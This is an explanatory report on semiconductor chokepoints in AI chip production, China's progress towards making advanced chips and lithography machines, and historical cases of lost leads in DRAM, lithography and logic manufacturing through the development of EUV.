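# How long a semiconductor chokepoint lasts: China's progress towards making its own advanced chips

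## What the chokepoint is and what it would mean for it to end

A semiconductor chokepoint is a step in chip production that depends on so few firms or countries that their governments can deny others access to it. Making the chips that train and run large AI systems involves several such steps, most of them controlled by firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States and its allies use this control to deny China the best chips and the machines for making them. China is spending heavily on its own suppliers.

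People who want to regulate AI itself also have a stake in the chokepoint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, anyone can count chips and add up their speed, and very few firms make them. A big data centre would still be hard to hide, and its chips could still be counted, whoever made them. But refusing to sell chips restricts a buyer only while the buyer has no other supplier.

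### Making one AI chip

To design an AI chip, engineers at a firm such as Nvidia use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. Three suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) hold 74% of the market for that software, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of every layer of the AI supply chain. Nvidia sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI work, but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For its leading products, that foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

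The foundry works on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask that carries one layer of the circuit, and shrinks the image onto a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, etching machines cut into the material underneath, and other machines lay down metal and insulation. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, one layer on top of another. According to Akimitsu, the five largest makers of chip factory equipment hold about 70% of the overall market, but lithography is more concentrated, with almost no room for companies beyond the leading makers.

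Light of shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). In immersion DUV, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer lets the lens focus finer detail than it could through air. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb it, so EUV machines have to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. They took decades to develop, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. The *Financial performance* chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report records sales of 48 EUV machines that year, the world's entire commercial supply, and 279 DUV machines of all types.

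Immersion DUV, the older technology, still prints most layers of every advanced chip, and EUV prints the finest ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A factory without EUV can get finer features by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its most advanced chips this way. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

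Immersion DUV is also a chokepoint, though a less famous one. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the only other maker of this class of equipment is Nikon of Japan, whose annual results (Nikon, 2026) show sales of 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024, three in the following year and none in the year to March 2026. ASML put its share of the immersion market at roughly 90%, as *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) reported, but on the latest sales its share is closer to 100%. Governments have only partly closed this chokepoint. China can still legally import some of these machines, and ASML's DUV business there beat the company's expectations in 2025.

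Foundries sell their manufacturing by process node, a generation of technology with a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number is a label for how densely the process packs transistors and no longer measures any length on the chip, so density itself is a better comparison. The research group Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, and 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production.

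Good current figures for leading-edge fabrication are hard to find. TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, a market research firm cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes chips made on older nodes, which many firms can produce, so TSMC's share at the newest nodes is almost certainly higher. Akimitsu puts 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, but that number comes from a 2021 source.

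The foundry cuts a finished wafer into dies, single pieces of silicon. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Two successive AI chips from Huawei, China's leading designer, use dies of about 665 and 400 square millimetres. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, their yields would be about 26% and 45%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC.

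A fast logic die can't run at full speed if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and placing the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between them. Three companies dominate HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix of South Korea 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Their ranking changes quickly. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, the investment firm Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales to $7.6 billion.

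The last step is packaging. A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. One bad connection can ruin the whole expensive package. According to Akimitsu, TSMC does about 90% of this kind of advanced packaging, so a country that could make its own logic and memory chips would still need to learn to do it.

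Akimitsu also scores these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Design software scores 2,030, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV 10,000. The index works well for comparing markets but can mislead about chokepoints, which depend on how many governments would have to agree to block sales. Counterpoint's latest shares would lower the HBM score to about 3,900, but only because Samsung gained on SK hynix, and a Chinese buyer is no better off when one Korean firm takes sales from another.

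China has this kind of power too, because it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely raise the cost of making one, but a factory that needs it has to stop if it can't get any. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such an input is losing the supply altogether.

### Four events that people call the end

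A claim that China has broken the chokepoint, or will by some date, can mean at least four things: a first working machine, production at commercial scale, chips as good as the leader's, or simply enough chips.

A first working Chinese EUV machine would show that Chinese engineers understand the physics and can obtain or build the parts, but not that a factory could use the machine. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes reports of partly built Chinese EUV prototypes that are most likely far from reliable. Even ASML, which already has a working EUV business, needs years to get a new type of machine ready for production. It recorded sales of two of its newest EUV machines, known as high-NA, in 2024 and four more in 2025. In September 2026, *Bits&Chips* reported that ASML expected them to reach production-grade availability by the end of the year.

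Production at commercial scale means ordinary factory use at high volume, which depends on throughput, uptime and yield. Knowing how to build a machine doesn't guarantee that factories will use it. Nikon has known how to build immersion machines for years and offers them for less than ASML does, yet it went a year without selling one. One reason, according to Van Gerven, is that a new machine has to align its pattern precisely with layers that an ASML machine has already printed. Nikon's case probably overstates the difficulty for a Chinese toolmaker, because Nikon's customers can buy from ASML instead, and a Chinese factory that can't will put up with a slower and less reliable machine. Even so, Epoch AI expects nothing substantial from China's work on advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

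China is further from matching TSMC's chips than from having a complete supply chain of its own, because TSMC keeps improving its processes. TSMC plans to bring a 1.6 nm-class process into production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no denser than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. If a Chinese EUV machine then went into volume production, it would let Chinese chipmakers reach nodes that TSMC had moved beyond years earlier.

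Whether China has enough chips depends on what it wants them for. Tom's Hardware found Chinese chips starting to compete for inference, the running of finished models, but still falling short for training new ones. CEIAS also reports that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia for training. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. But imports of Nvidia chips were uncertain all year and the Chinese government was pressing buyers towards local suppliers, so domestic products could hold that share even during a severe shortage.

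These events can fall many years apart, and in almost any order. China could have enough chips to run everyday AI services while still printing all of them on imported Dutch machines. It could demonstrate a working EUV prototype in a year when its output of AI chips hardly changed. On the estimates above, domestic suppliers already dominate Chinese purchases in 2026, Chinese-made advanced lithography comes after 2030, and nobody can say when the best Chinese chip will match the best foreign one. Which of these events matters depends on the policy's aim. A policy meant to track every advanced chip stops working once China makes enough chips outside the tracking system, even mediocre ones, but a policy meant only to keep China behind can keep working long after that.

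### How to measure a lead

No single number measures all of this. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* assesses each layer of the AI industry on market scale, supply share and technological capability, and a country can do well on one and badly on another. Arguments about Chinese chips most often use four measures.

The most common measure of the gap is years behind in process node. CEIAS puts China's manufacturing of logic chips three to five years behind TSMC and its leading memory maker, CXMT, three to four years behind the global leaders. Such a figure measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. People often mistake it for the time the follower needs to catch up, which may be much longer if the next step requires a machine the follower can't buy. It also leaves out yield and volume, since a foundry that scraps most of its wafers can be on the same node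 as one that scraps few.

Performance per chip is closer to what users care about. Huawei's strongest chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, delivers about half the arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's throughput on paper. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. The 950DT moves data to and from memory at half the B300's rate, and if it costs about $20,000 to the B300's $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips in one system, with 384 in a 2025 design compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. These figures leave out software. Nvidia's programming tools are more mature and keep its chips busier, so Epoch AI thinks the gap in real use is probably wider than the one on paper.

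Total output is the number of chips multiplied by the computing power of each. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated throughput of one H100. Counting chips alone would overstate Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but less than 4% of the computing power. Because the unit is based on rated throughput, it doesn't capture differences in memory, networking or software. Annual production also leaves out some of the computing power available to China, which includes imported, smuggled and stockpiled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

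Market share is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor measure of progress in advanced chips. SMIC nearly matched Samsung in the second quarter of 2026, with 5.4% of foundry revenue to Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes SMIC's growth that quarter to early stocking by PC makers, the minor chips that surround AI processors, and flash memory in short supply. SMIC could grow in these ways without catching up with anyone at the leading edge.

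Memory is a starker case. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, but Counterpoint's table of HBM suppliers doesn't list the company. Revenue also depends on prices. According to *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times what it was a year earlier, on only about 4% more memory. CXMT's share slipped to 9% that quarter, and Counterpoint expects more pressure on it as rivals ship their newest, most expensive HBM. Its share could fall even if it made more memory than before.

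## How earlier leads in chipmaking were lost, 1970s to 2010s

Market share is the best record of earlier contests for the lead in chipmaking, though it may be a poor measure of China's progress. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, American firms lost the lead in memory chips, then in lithography machines, then in the most advanced logic chips. Japanese firms took the first two leads and later lost them. Some of these leads had looked secure five years before they ended. But the firms that took them could buy the same machines or parts as the leader, which Chinese firms often can't. The Soviet Union, which also couldn't legally buy them, never caught up.

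### Memory chips, a lead lost twice

In 1970 Intel began selling the 1103, the West's first mass-produced DRAM, which held 1,024 bits (1K). Each new generation held four times as much as the last. American firms' peak market share fell with each generation, from 95% for 1K chips to 83% for 4K, 59% for 16K, 29% for 64K and 8% for 256K, according to *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999). Japanese firms had the rest. They passed the Americans in 64K chips in 1981, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and by 1987 they had 80% of the whole DRAM market.

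Money was a large part of why American memory makers lost ground to Japanese rivals. The American firms were mostly independent chip companies, which cut investment in each downturn and ran short of capacity in the next boom. The Japanese firms were divisions of big electronics groups such as NEC and Hitachi, which could pay for new factories with money from their other businesses. From 1973 to 1978, American producers spent 12% of their sales on plant and equipment and Japanese producers spent 17.8%, according to *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015). A recession delayed American production of the 16K memory chip, which came out in 1976, and the three leading firms then had manufacturing trouble. By mid-1979, Japanese firms had 42% of the market for it.

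American firms insisted on radical new designs and processes for the 64K memory chip, while Japanese firms chose a conservative design that let them scale up their existing process. Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor ran into production problems. This gave the Japanese a head start in lowering unit costs, which fall as a factory makes more chips and its engineers learn what ruins them. The quality of Japanese chips also improved. When Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one. Prices collapsed in the recession of 1985, and all but two of the American firms that sold chips on the open market stopped making DRAM.

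The Japanese also had some luck. In the early 1970s nearly half of Japan's integrated circuits went into desktop calculators, so its firms learned to make CMOS, a low-power type of circuit. American memory makers preferred a cheaper type. By 1984 CMOS was the cheaper of the two, and much of the Americans' manufacturing experience had become obsolete.

Korea then took the lead from Japan in much the same way. Samsung produced its first commercial DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984. It licensed the design from the American firm Micron, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an anonymous online history. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and Korea passed Japan in memory overall in 1999. From 1987 to 1992, Samsung's chip division invested about 40% of its revenue, nearly double the industry average. It also moved early to eight-inch wafers, when most rivals still used six-inch ones. The larger wafers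 gave 1.8 times the output and normally needed 1.4 times the investment. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much because it bought the machines at a discount during a slump, so it got 50% more output for each dollar invested.

Two other things helped Samsung. Toshiba and NEC, then the largest DRAM makers, built their memory cells down into the silicon. They had trouble with yield and had to switch to stacking the cells upwards, as Samsung had done from the start. In 1986 the United States, trying to protect its own chipmakers, also agreed a trade deal with Japan that in effect set a minimum price for DRAM. According to Shin, this gave Korean chipmakers a respite in which they could recover some of their investment before prices fell again.

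Nobody has taken the lead in memory from Korea since. Samsung was the largest DRAM maker for more than three decades, until another Korean company, SK hynix, overtook it in 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Thanks, Nvidia*, 2025). From 1993 to 2000, Samsung invested 4.7 times as much in DRAM each year as the average of its four main Japanese rivals. A leader that keeps outspending its rivals can apparently stay ahead for a long time.

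### Lithography machines: from GCA to Nikon to ASML

American firms had nearly 90% of the lithography market in the late 1970s, according to *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995). Perkin-Elmer's Micralign, launched in 1973, projected the pattern for a whole wafer in one scan. GCA's stepper, launched in 1976, exposed one small area at a time, which was slower but printed finer detail. In a 1991 report to the Senate, the US International Trade Commission found that the American share of sales had fallen from 58% in 1982 to 18% in 1989, while the Japanese share had risen from 35% to 71%. American sales fell only from $240 million to $215 million over that period, but the market nearly tripled, and Nikon and Canon took almost all the growth.

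GCA itself fell faster. It had about 90% of the world market for steppers in 1980, according to Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*. Its share fell to 48% by 1984, and in 1985 it was roughly level with Nikon. After that its sales collapsed.

Nikon had begun work on lithography in 1976. A research programme run by the Japanese government and five chipmakers ordered a prototype from it, and Toshiba gave technical help. The president of a rival American toolmaker told the USITC that Nikon took a GCA machine apart, studied it and built a very bad copy. Japanese chipmakers then put the copy beside a GCA machine in a working factory and spent three or four years helping Nikon improve it. Nikon's American subsidiary replied that the company had developed the stepper independently, using its long experience with lenses and precision measurement. Both accounts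 are probably partly right, since Nikon's machine was soon better than the one it had supposedly copied. By 1981 it could expose a square 15 millimetres across instead of 10, more than twice the area, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)*.

GCA was also partly to blame. A former GCA official blamed unreliable machines and the company's assumption that whatever satisfied American customers should satisfy Japanese ones. Perkin-Elmer's mistake was to spend well over $100 million in the mid-1980s on a machine that would both step and scan, which it couldn't get to work well enough to sell. The best lithography machines did work this way by the late 1990s, but by then the leading sellers were Nikon, Canon and ASML.

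American chipmakers tried to regain the lead through a consortium, Sematech, which gave GCA an estimated $60 million to $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback*. GCA used the money to build a machine that many people in the industry thought better than anything from Nikon or Canon, but it still went out of business in 1993. By then its customers had built their factories around other firms' machines.

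American toolmakers did better in other kinds of equipment. In 1989 they still led in ion implantation (firing atoms into silicon to change how it conducts) and in depositing thin films. They lost ground elsewhere partly because they had taught their competitors. Tokyo Electron entered the market for etching machines through a joint venture with the American firm Lam Research. It bought out Lam's share in about 1986, improved the technology and by 1989 was selling more etching machines than Lam.

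Nikon and Canon together held 70% to 75% of the lithography market until about 1995. ASML, which people from the Dutch electronics company Philips had set up in 1984, had 14% in 1995. By the first half of 2002 it had 45%, compared with 31% for Nikon and 20% for Canon. Many people in the industry attributed ASML's rise to its use of outside suppliers and its modular design, which let engineers build each part separately. Chuma and Aoshima interviewed engineers at all three companies and doubted this explanation. Assembly and adjustment took about as long at ASML as at the Japanese firms, and Nikon's and Canon's lenses had been better until the mid-1990s.

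One explanation for why Nikon and Canon lost their lead to ASML is that one company could no longer improve lithography by itself. As chip features approached the smallest size the light could print, the result depended increasingly on the light-sensitive coating, the mask and the chipmaker's process. ASML worked on all of these with other firms at IMEC, a research institute in Belgium. In 1999, one IMEC project brought together coating makers, mask specialists and engineers from Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments around an ASML machine. Nikon and Canon had no comparable institute to work with, and until the late 1990s their Japanese customers told them almost nothing about what happened inside their factories. The close ties to Japanese chipmakers that had helped Nikon beat GCA had become much less useful.

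### Intel, TSMC and the move of factories to Asia

Intel had lost its lead in making microprocessors by 2018. Only three years earlier, Shin had written that nobody had ever displaced Intel in microprocessors. The analyst Ben Thompson, who had called Intel the best microprocessor manufacturer in the world in 2013, wrote in Stratechery's *Intel and the Danger of Integration* (2018) that his earlier article was out of date. AMD, which designs processors and pays TSMC to make them, was about to ship 7 nm chips before Intel had anything equivalent in volume, and it had never before beaten Intel to a new node.

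The direct cause was a technical gamble on Intel's 10 nm process, which was roughly comparable to TSMC's 7 nm despite the name. Intel tried to shrink its transistors very aggressively, with a new wiring metal and an elaborate form of multipatterning, while TSMC chose a less dense process and delivered it on schedule. Intel's yields were bad and took three years to fix. By the time Intel was shipping in volume, TSMC had sold more than half a million 7 nm wafers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death*. Intel had made the same mistake with the 64K DRAM, when it also tried to change too much at once.

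Customers had also moved to TSMC. It made chips for Apple, Nvidia, AMD and many others, so it could spread the cost of each new process over all their orders and learn from all their wafers. Intel made almost nothing but its own designs. In late 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that outside customers still had relatively little interest in Intel's newest process, 18A, partly because Intel hadn't designed it from the beginning for other firms to use.

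Each new manufacturing process has cost more than the last, and most firms have stopped trying to keep up. WikiChip counted only three companies able to make the most advanced logic chips in 2020: Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The number of memory makers also fell. Sixteen companies were making DRAM in mid-1979. The Asia Business Daily reports that the German firm Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida, once Japan's largest DRAM maker, collapsed in 2012, leaving three large producers. With so few producers left, each firm's decisions matter more. Paolo Gargini, an industry veteran, told Communications of the ACM that two suppliers at the leading edge were enough and three were great.

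America's share of world chipmaking capacity fell more slowly, and several countries gained from the decline. The share was 37% in 1990, 12% in 2020 and 10% in 2022, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's trade association. For logic chips below 10 nm, the American share in 2022 was zero. The main reason for the decline is cost. The consulting firm BCG estimated that building and running a new factory for ten years costs about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and that government incentives account for 40% to 70% of the difference. Based on announced projects, SIA expects the American share of total capacity to rise to 14% by 2032.

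The United States lost most of its share of chip production but kept the chokepoint. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea used American, Dutch and Japanese machines, so the United States and its allies still had a say over who could make chips.

### The Soviet Union, which had to copy

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. The Soviet Union had started copying American chips early. In the early 1960s a Soviet engineer, Boris Malin, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in America. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics told his engineers to copy it. According to The CPUShack Museum's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), it was easy to make a few such chips but far harder to build a factory for them.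 Pilot production took from 1962 to 1965 to organise, and real production began only in 1969.

Twenty years later, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was still four to six years behind the United States in microprocessors and three to five in memory chips, and expected the gap to grow (*Soviet Computer Technology*, 1985). Soviet copies of particular American processors had appeared four to seven years after the originals. These figures compare only when equivalent products first appeared. The CIA thought the lag would be several years longer if quality and volume were included.

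Copying itself caused part of the delay. A copyist can't start until the original is on sale, and a finished chip shows the layout of the circuit but not the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings used to make it. By the time a copy works, the leader is selling a newer chip. Japanese firms had the same trouble in the early 1970s. They were closing in on the 1K DRAM when American firms brought out the 4K, and on the 4K when the Americans brought out the 16K. They caught up by working on two generations at once, so that their 64K chip was ready at about the same time as the American one. Samsung later worked on the 4M and 16M generations at the same time.

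The Soviet Union had a harder time improving its chipmaking because it made so few chips. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that, and pointed out that American firms owed much of their high yield to large volumes, which quickly exposed production problems. Chris Miller, a historian of the industry, argues similarly in Big Think that the United States had a vast civilian market to pay for scale and research, as well as suppliers in Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia, while the Soviets had neither.

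Soviet-bloc intelligence services got around the embargo by setting up dummy firms in Western Europe to buy restricted technology, including microelectronics, according to an intelligence report published by the Congressional Research Service (1982). Sometimes the Soviets could simply buy a factory. A Japanese company built them a complete plant in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older magnetic technology, and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the company stopped making such memory itself. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The Japanese machines worked, but the Soviet metals used in them were of too poor quality.

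It is hard to say how much of the Soviet failure was due to the embargo. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study of Soviet technology imports, found that the country learned little from foreign technology in the industries that lagged most, for the same political and economic reasons that made them lag, but learned well in high-priority sectors, mainly military ones. According to the CIA, Soviet managers had little reason to risk anything new and worried mostly about meeting production quotas. An embargo on a country with these problems probably looks more effective than the same embargo would be elsewhere.

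### How far these cases apply to China

The table gives two intervals for each lead, both ending when the leader lost it. One starts when the lead still looked secure, and the other starts when the challenger entered the business.

| Lead | Still secure | Lost | Years | Years from challenger's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM: United States to Japan | 1976 | 1981 | 5 | about 10 |
| DRAM: Japan to Korea | 1987 | 1992 (Samsung largest firm) | 5 | 8 |
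| Steppers: GCA to Nikon | 1980 | 1985 | 5 | 9 |
| Lithography: Nikon and Canon to ASML | 1995 | 2002 | 7 | 18 |
| Leading-edge logic: Intel to TSMC | 2013 | 2018 | 5 | 31 |
| Chip factories: US share from 37% to 12% | 1990 | 2020 | 30 | no single challenger |

The five-year figures are a bad basis for a forecast. They measure how quickly a lead can disappear once it starts to shrink, and nobody in 1980 or 2013 could have known that the decline had begun. The list also contains only leads that were lost. Including Korea's long lead in memory would make the record look much less alarming.

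The last column is more relevant to China, but its times come from challengers that had easier access to technology than China has. Before 1976 Japanese chipmakers depended entirely on American equipment, and the research programme meant to end that dependence spent a quarter to a third of its money on American machines. Korea was importing 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, three years before Samsung took the lead. TSMC and Intel bought from the same toolmakers. In each case the challenger won by using the available machines better or by buying more of them. A Chinese foundry can't do either at the leading edge without EUV.

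Nikon and ASML are closer precedents for what China needs to do, since they had to build their own machines. But Nikon had a GCA machine to study and customers who already knew how to run one. ASML got its lenses from Carl Zeiss in Germany and the lasers for its newer machines mainly from an American company, Cymer. A Chinese toolmaker that loses access to such suppliers has to find replacements for them as well as for ASML. It would also have to build a machine far more difficult to make than any on sale in 1980.

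In other ways China is better placed than these comparisons suggest. Toshiba helped Nikon with its early machines even though it could have kept buying from GCA, and a Chinese factory under export controls has more reason to help a domestic toolmaker. China also has most of what the Soviet Union lacked, including a huge civilian electronics market and chip companies that sell abroad. No Soviet chipmaker came near CXMT's share of the world DRAM market. China seems likely to need longer than Japan or Korea did and to do much better than the Soviet Union, which leaves a very wide range of possible outcomes.

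An embargo also can't protect a leader from its own mistakes. GCA neglected its customers, and Intel tried to do too much in one manufacturing process. Leaders will make such mistakes again. But the rivals that benefited already had a competitive product, and at the leading edge such a rival is more likely to be another firm in an allied country than a Chinese one.

These intervals all measure how long it took to overtake the leader, but a country can benefit greatly from chips without doing that. The CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects, because those projects needed few of them. Other users faced shortages. Large AI systems need very many advanced chips, so a country that can make only a few good ones is worse off today than the Soviet military was then.

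## One supplier of EUV machines and the first export controls, 1997 to 2022

By 2002 ASML was selling more lithography machines than Nikon or Canon, but all three companies were still working on EUV, which the industry expected to need within a few years. Chipmakers didn't use EUV machines in ordinary production until 2019, and by then Nikon and Canon had given up on the technology. Because ASML was the only seller left, the United States had to persuade just one other government to keep EUV out of China.

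### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine gets its light from tin. A generator drops beads of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber 50,000 times a second. Cameras track each bead and a laser hits it twice. The first pulse flattens the bead so it absorbs more of the second, which turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project. The newest light sources repeat this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

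Mirrors then carry the light to the wafer. Each mirror has more than 100 very thin layers of silicon and molybdenum. The mask has to be a mirror too, reflecting the light in some places and absorbing it in others, whereas in a DUV machine the light shines through a glass mask. *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021) counted 11 mirrors, including the mask. If each reflected 70% of the light that reached it, only about 2% would get to the wafer, so the source has to be very powerful to expose wafers at a useful rate.

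Many materials give off gas in the vacuum inside the machine, so engineers had to choose and clean every part carefully. They also couldn't use fans for cooling, because there is no air to move. The finished machine weighs 180 tonnes and has about 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers. ASML makes only about 15% of it, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

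### Why it took more than twenty years

When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986, the audience doubted that anyone could make an image by bending X-rays. American government laboratories took up the idea but lost their federal funding for it in the mid-1990s. Intel's research director then proposed that the company back an industry-wide project. Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, pounded the table in anger, according to the optics society SPIE's profile *Hiroo Kinoshita*, but the company's co-founder Gordon Moore saw no alternative. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers set up a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories and aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004.

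That year, a task force at Sematech, the consortium that had tried to save GCA, still ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to DUV, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999 and in 2001 assigned a small team to build a prototype. The table compares the progress of EUV and immersion DUV. Most of its dates come from Hofman and from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

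| Year | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | ASML ships its first immersion machine | EUV LLC's original target for a factory-ready machine |
| 2006 | | ASML ships demonstration tools to research centres in Belgium and New York |
| 2008 | | The New York centre makes the first full-size test chips |
| 2009 | NXT:1950i, the start of ASML's main immersion line | |
| 2010 | | NXE:3100, a prototype for chipmakers to experiment with |
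| 2013 | | NXE:3300, the first machine ASML sold for production |
| 2015 | NXT:1980Di, able to make 7 nm chips by multipatterning | |
| 2017 | | NXE:3400B, the first model for high-volume production |
| 2018 | TSMC makes 7 nm chips commercially | |
| 2019 | | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially at 7 nm |
| 2020 | | TSMC uses EUV commercially at 5 nm |

ASML had expected EUV to reach volume production much sooner. Jos Benschop, who started its EUV programme in 1997, once predicted that this would happen in 2006. In 2019 he told a workshop that he had been 13 years out. Others were too pessimistic. In 2005 a keynote speaker at an industry event wrongly predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

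The hardest technical problem was the light source, which delivered one watt in the 2010 prototype. ASML needed 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour, so by simple proportion one watt was enough for a wafer every two hours. Reliability took time as well. In 2019 ASML rated its newest model at 170 wafers an hour and reported a demonstration of just over 2,000 wafers in a day under a memory maker's conditions, about half of what the machine would expose in 24 hours at its rated speed.

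Chipmakers also had to learn to use the machine. They needed defect-free masks, light-sensitive coatings that worked with EUV, and design software that took advantage of it. A change to one affected the others. Benschop said customers took one or two process nodes to master all this. Samsung received the first prototype in 2010 and sold the first phones with EUV-made chips in 2019.

EUV also became less urgent because the older DUV technology kept improving. Immersion and multipatterning let chipmakers keep shrinking their circuits, though this took many more steps. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. TSMC still started 7 nm production without EUV.

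### Why only ASML was left

Nikon and Canon had been studying EUV for years before ASML took it up, but they put much of their effort into other methods. Canon worked on X-ray lithography until 2001 and Nikon on electron beams until 2005. Canon left EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. By then, staying in had become far more expensive. Toolmakers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, but the prototype that ASML shipped in 2010 cost $120 million.

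American policy also favoured ASML. The United States refused to let EUV LLC license its work to Japanese toolmakers. The technology came partly from government laboratories, and Japan was then the main rival of the American chip industry. American and Japanese firms both regarded the Netherlands as neutral ground. ASML got into the consortium by promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components of its EUV machines from American suppliers. In 2001 it bought the last American lithography company, SVG, which had long supplied Intel.

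A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that shutting out the Japanese had prevented real competition in EUV. This probably overstates the effect, since the American and Japanese consortia were exchanging technical results by 2001, and in 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep the company working on EUV. Still, a policy meant to protect American firms from Japan helped create the monopoly that the United States later used against China.

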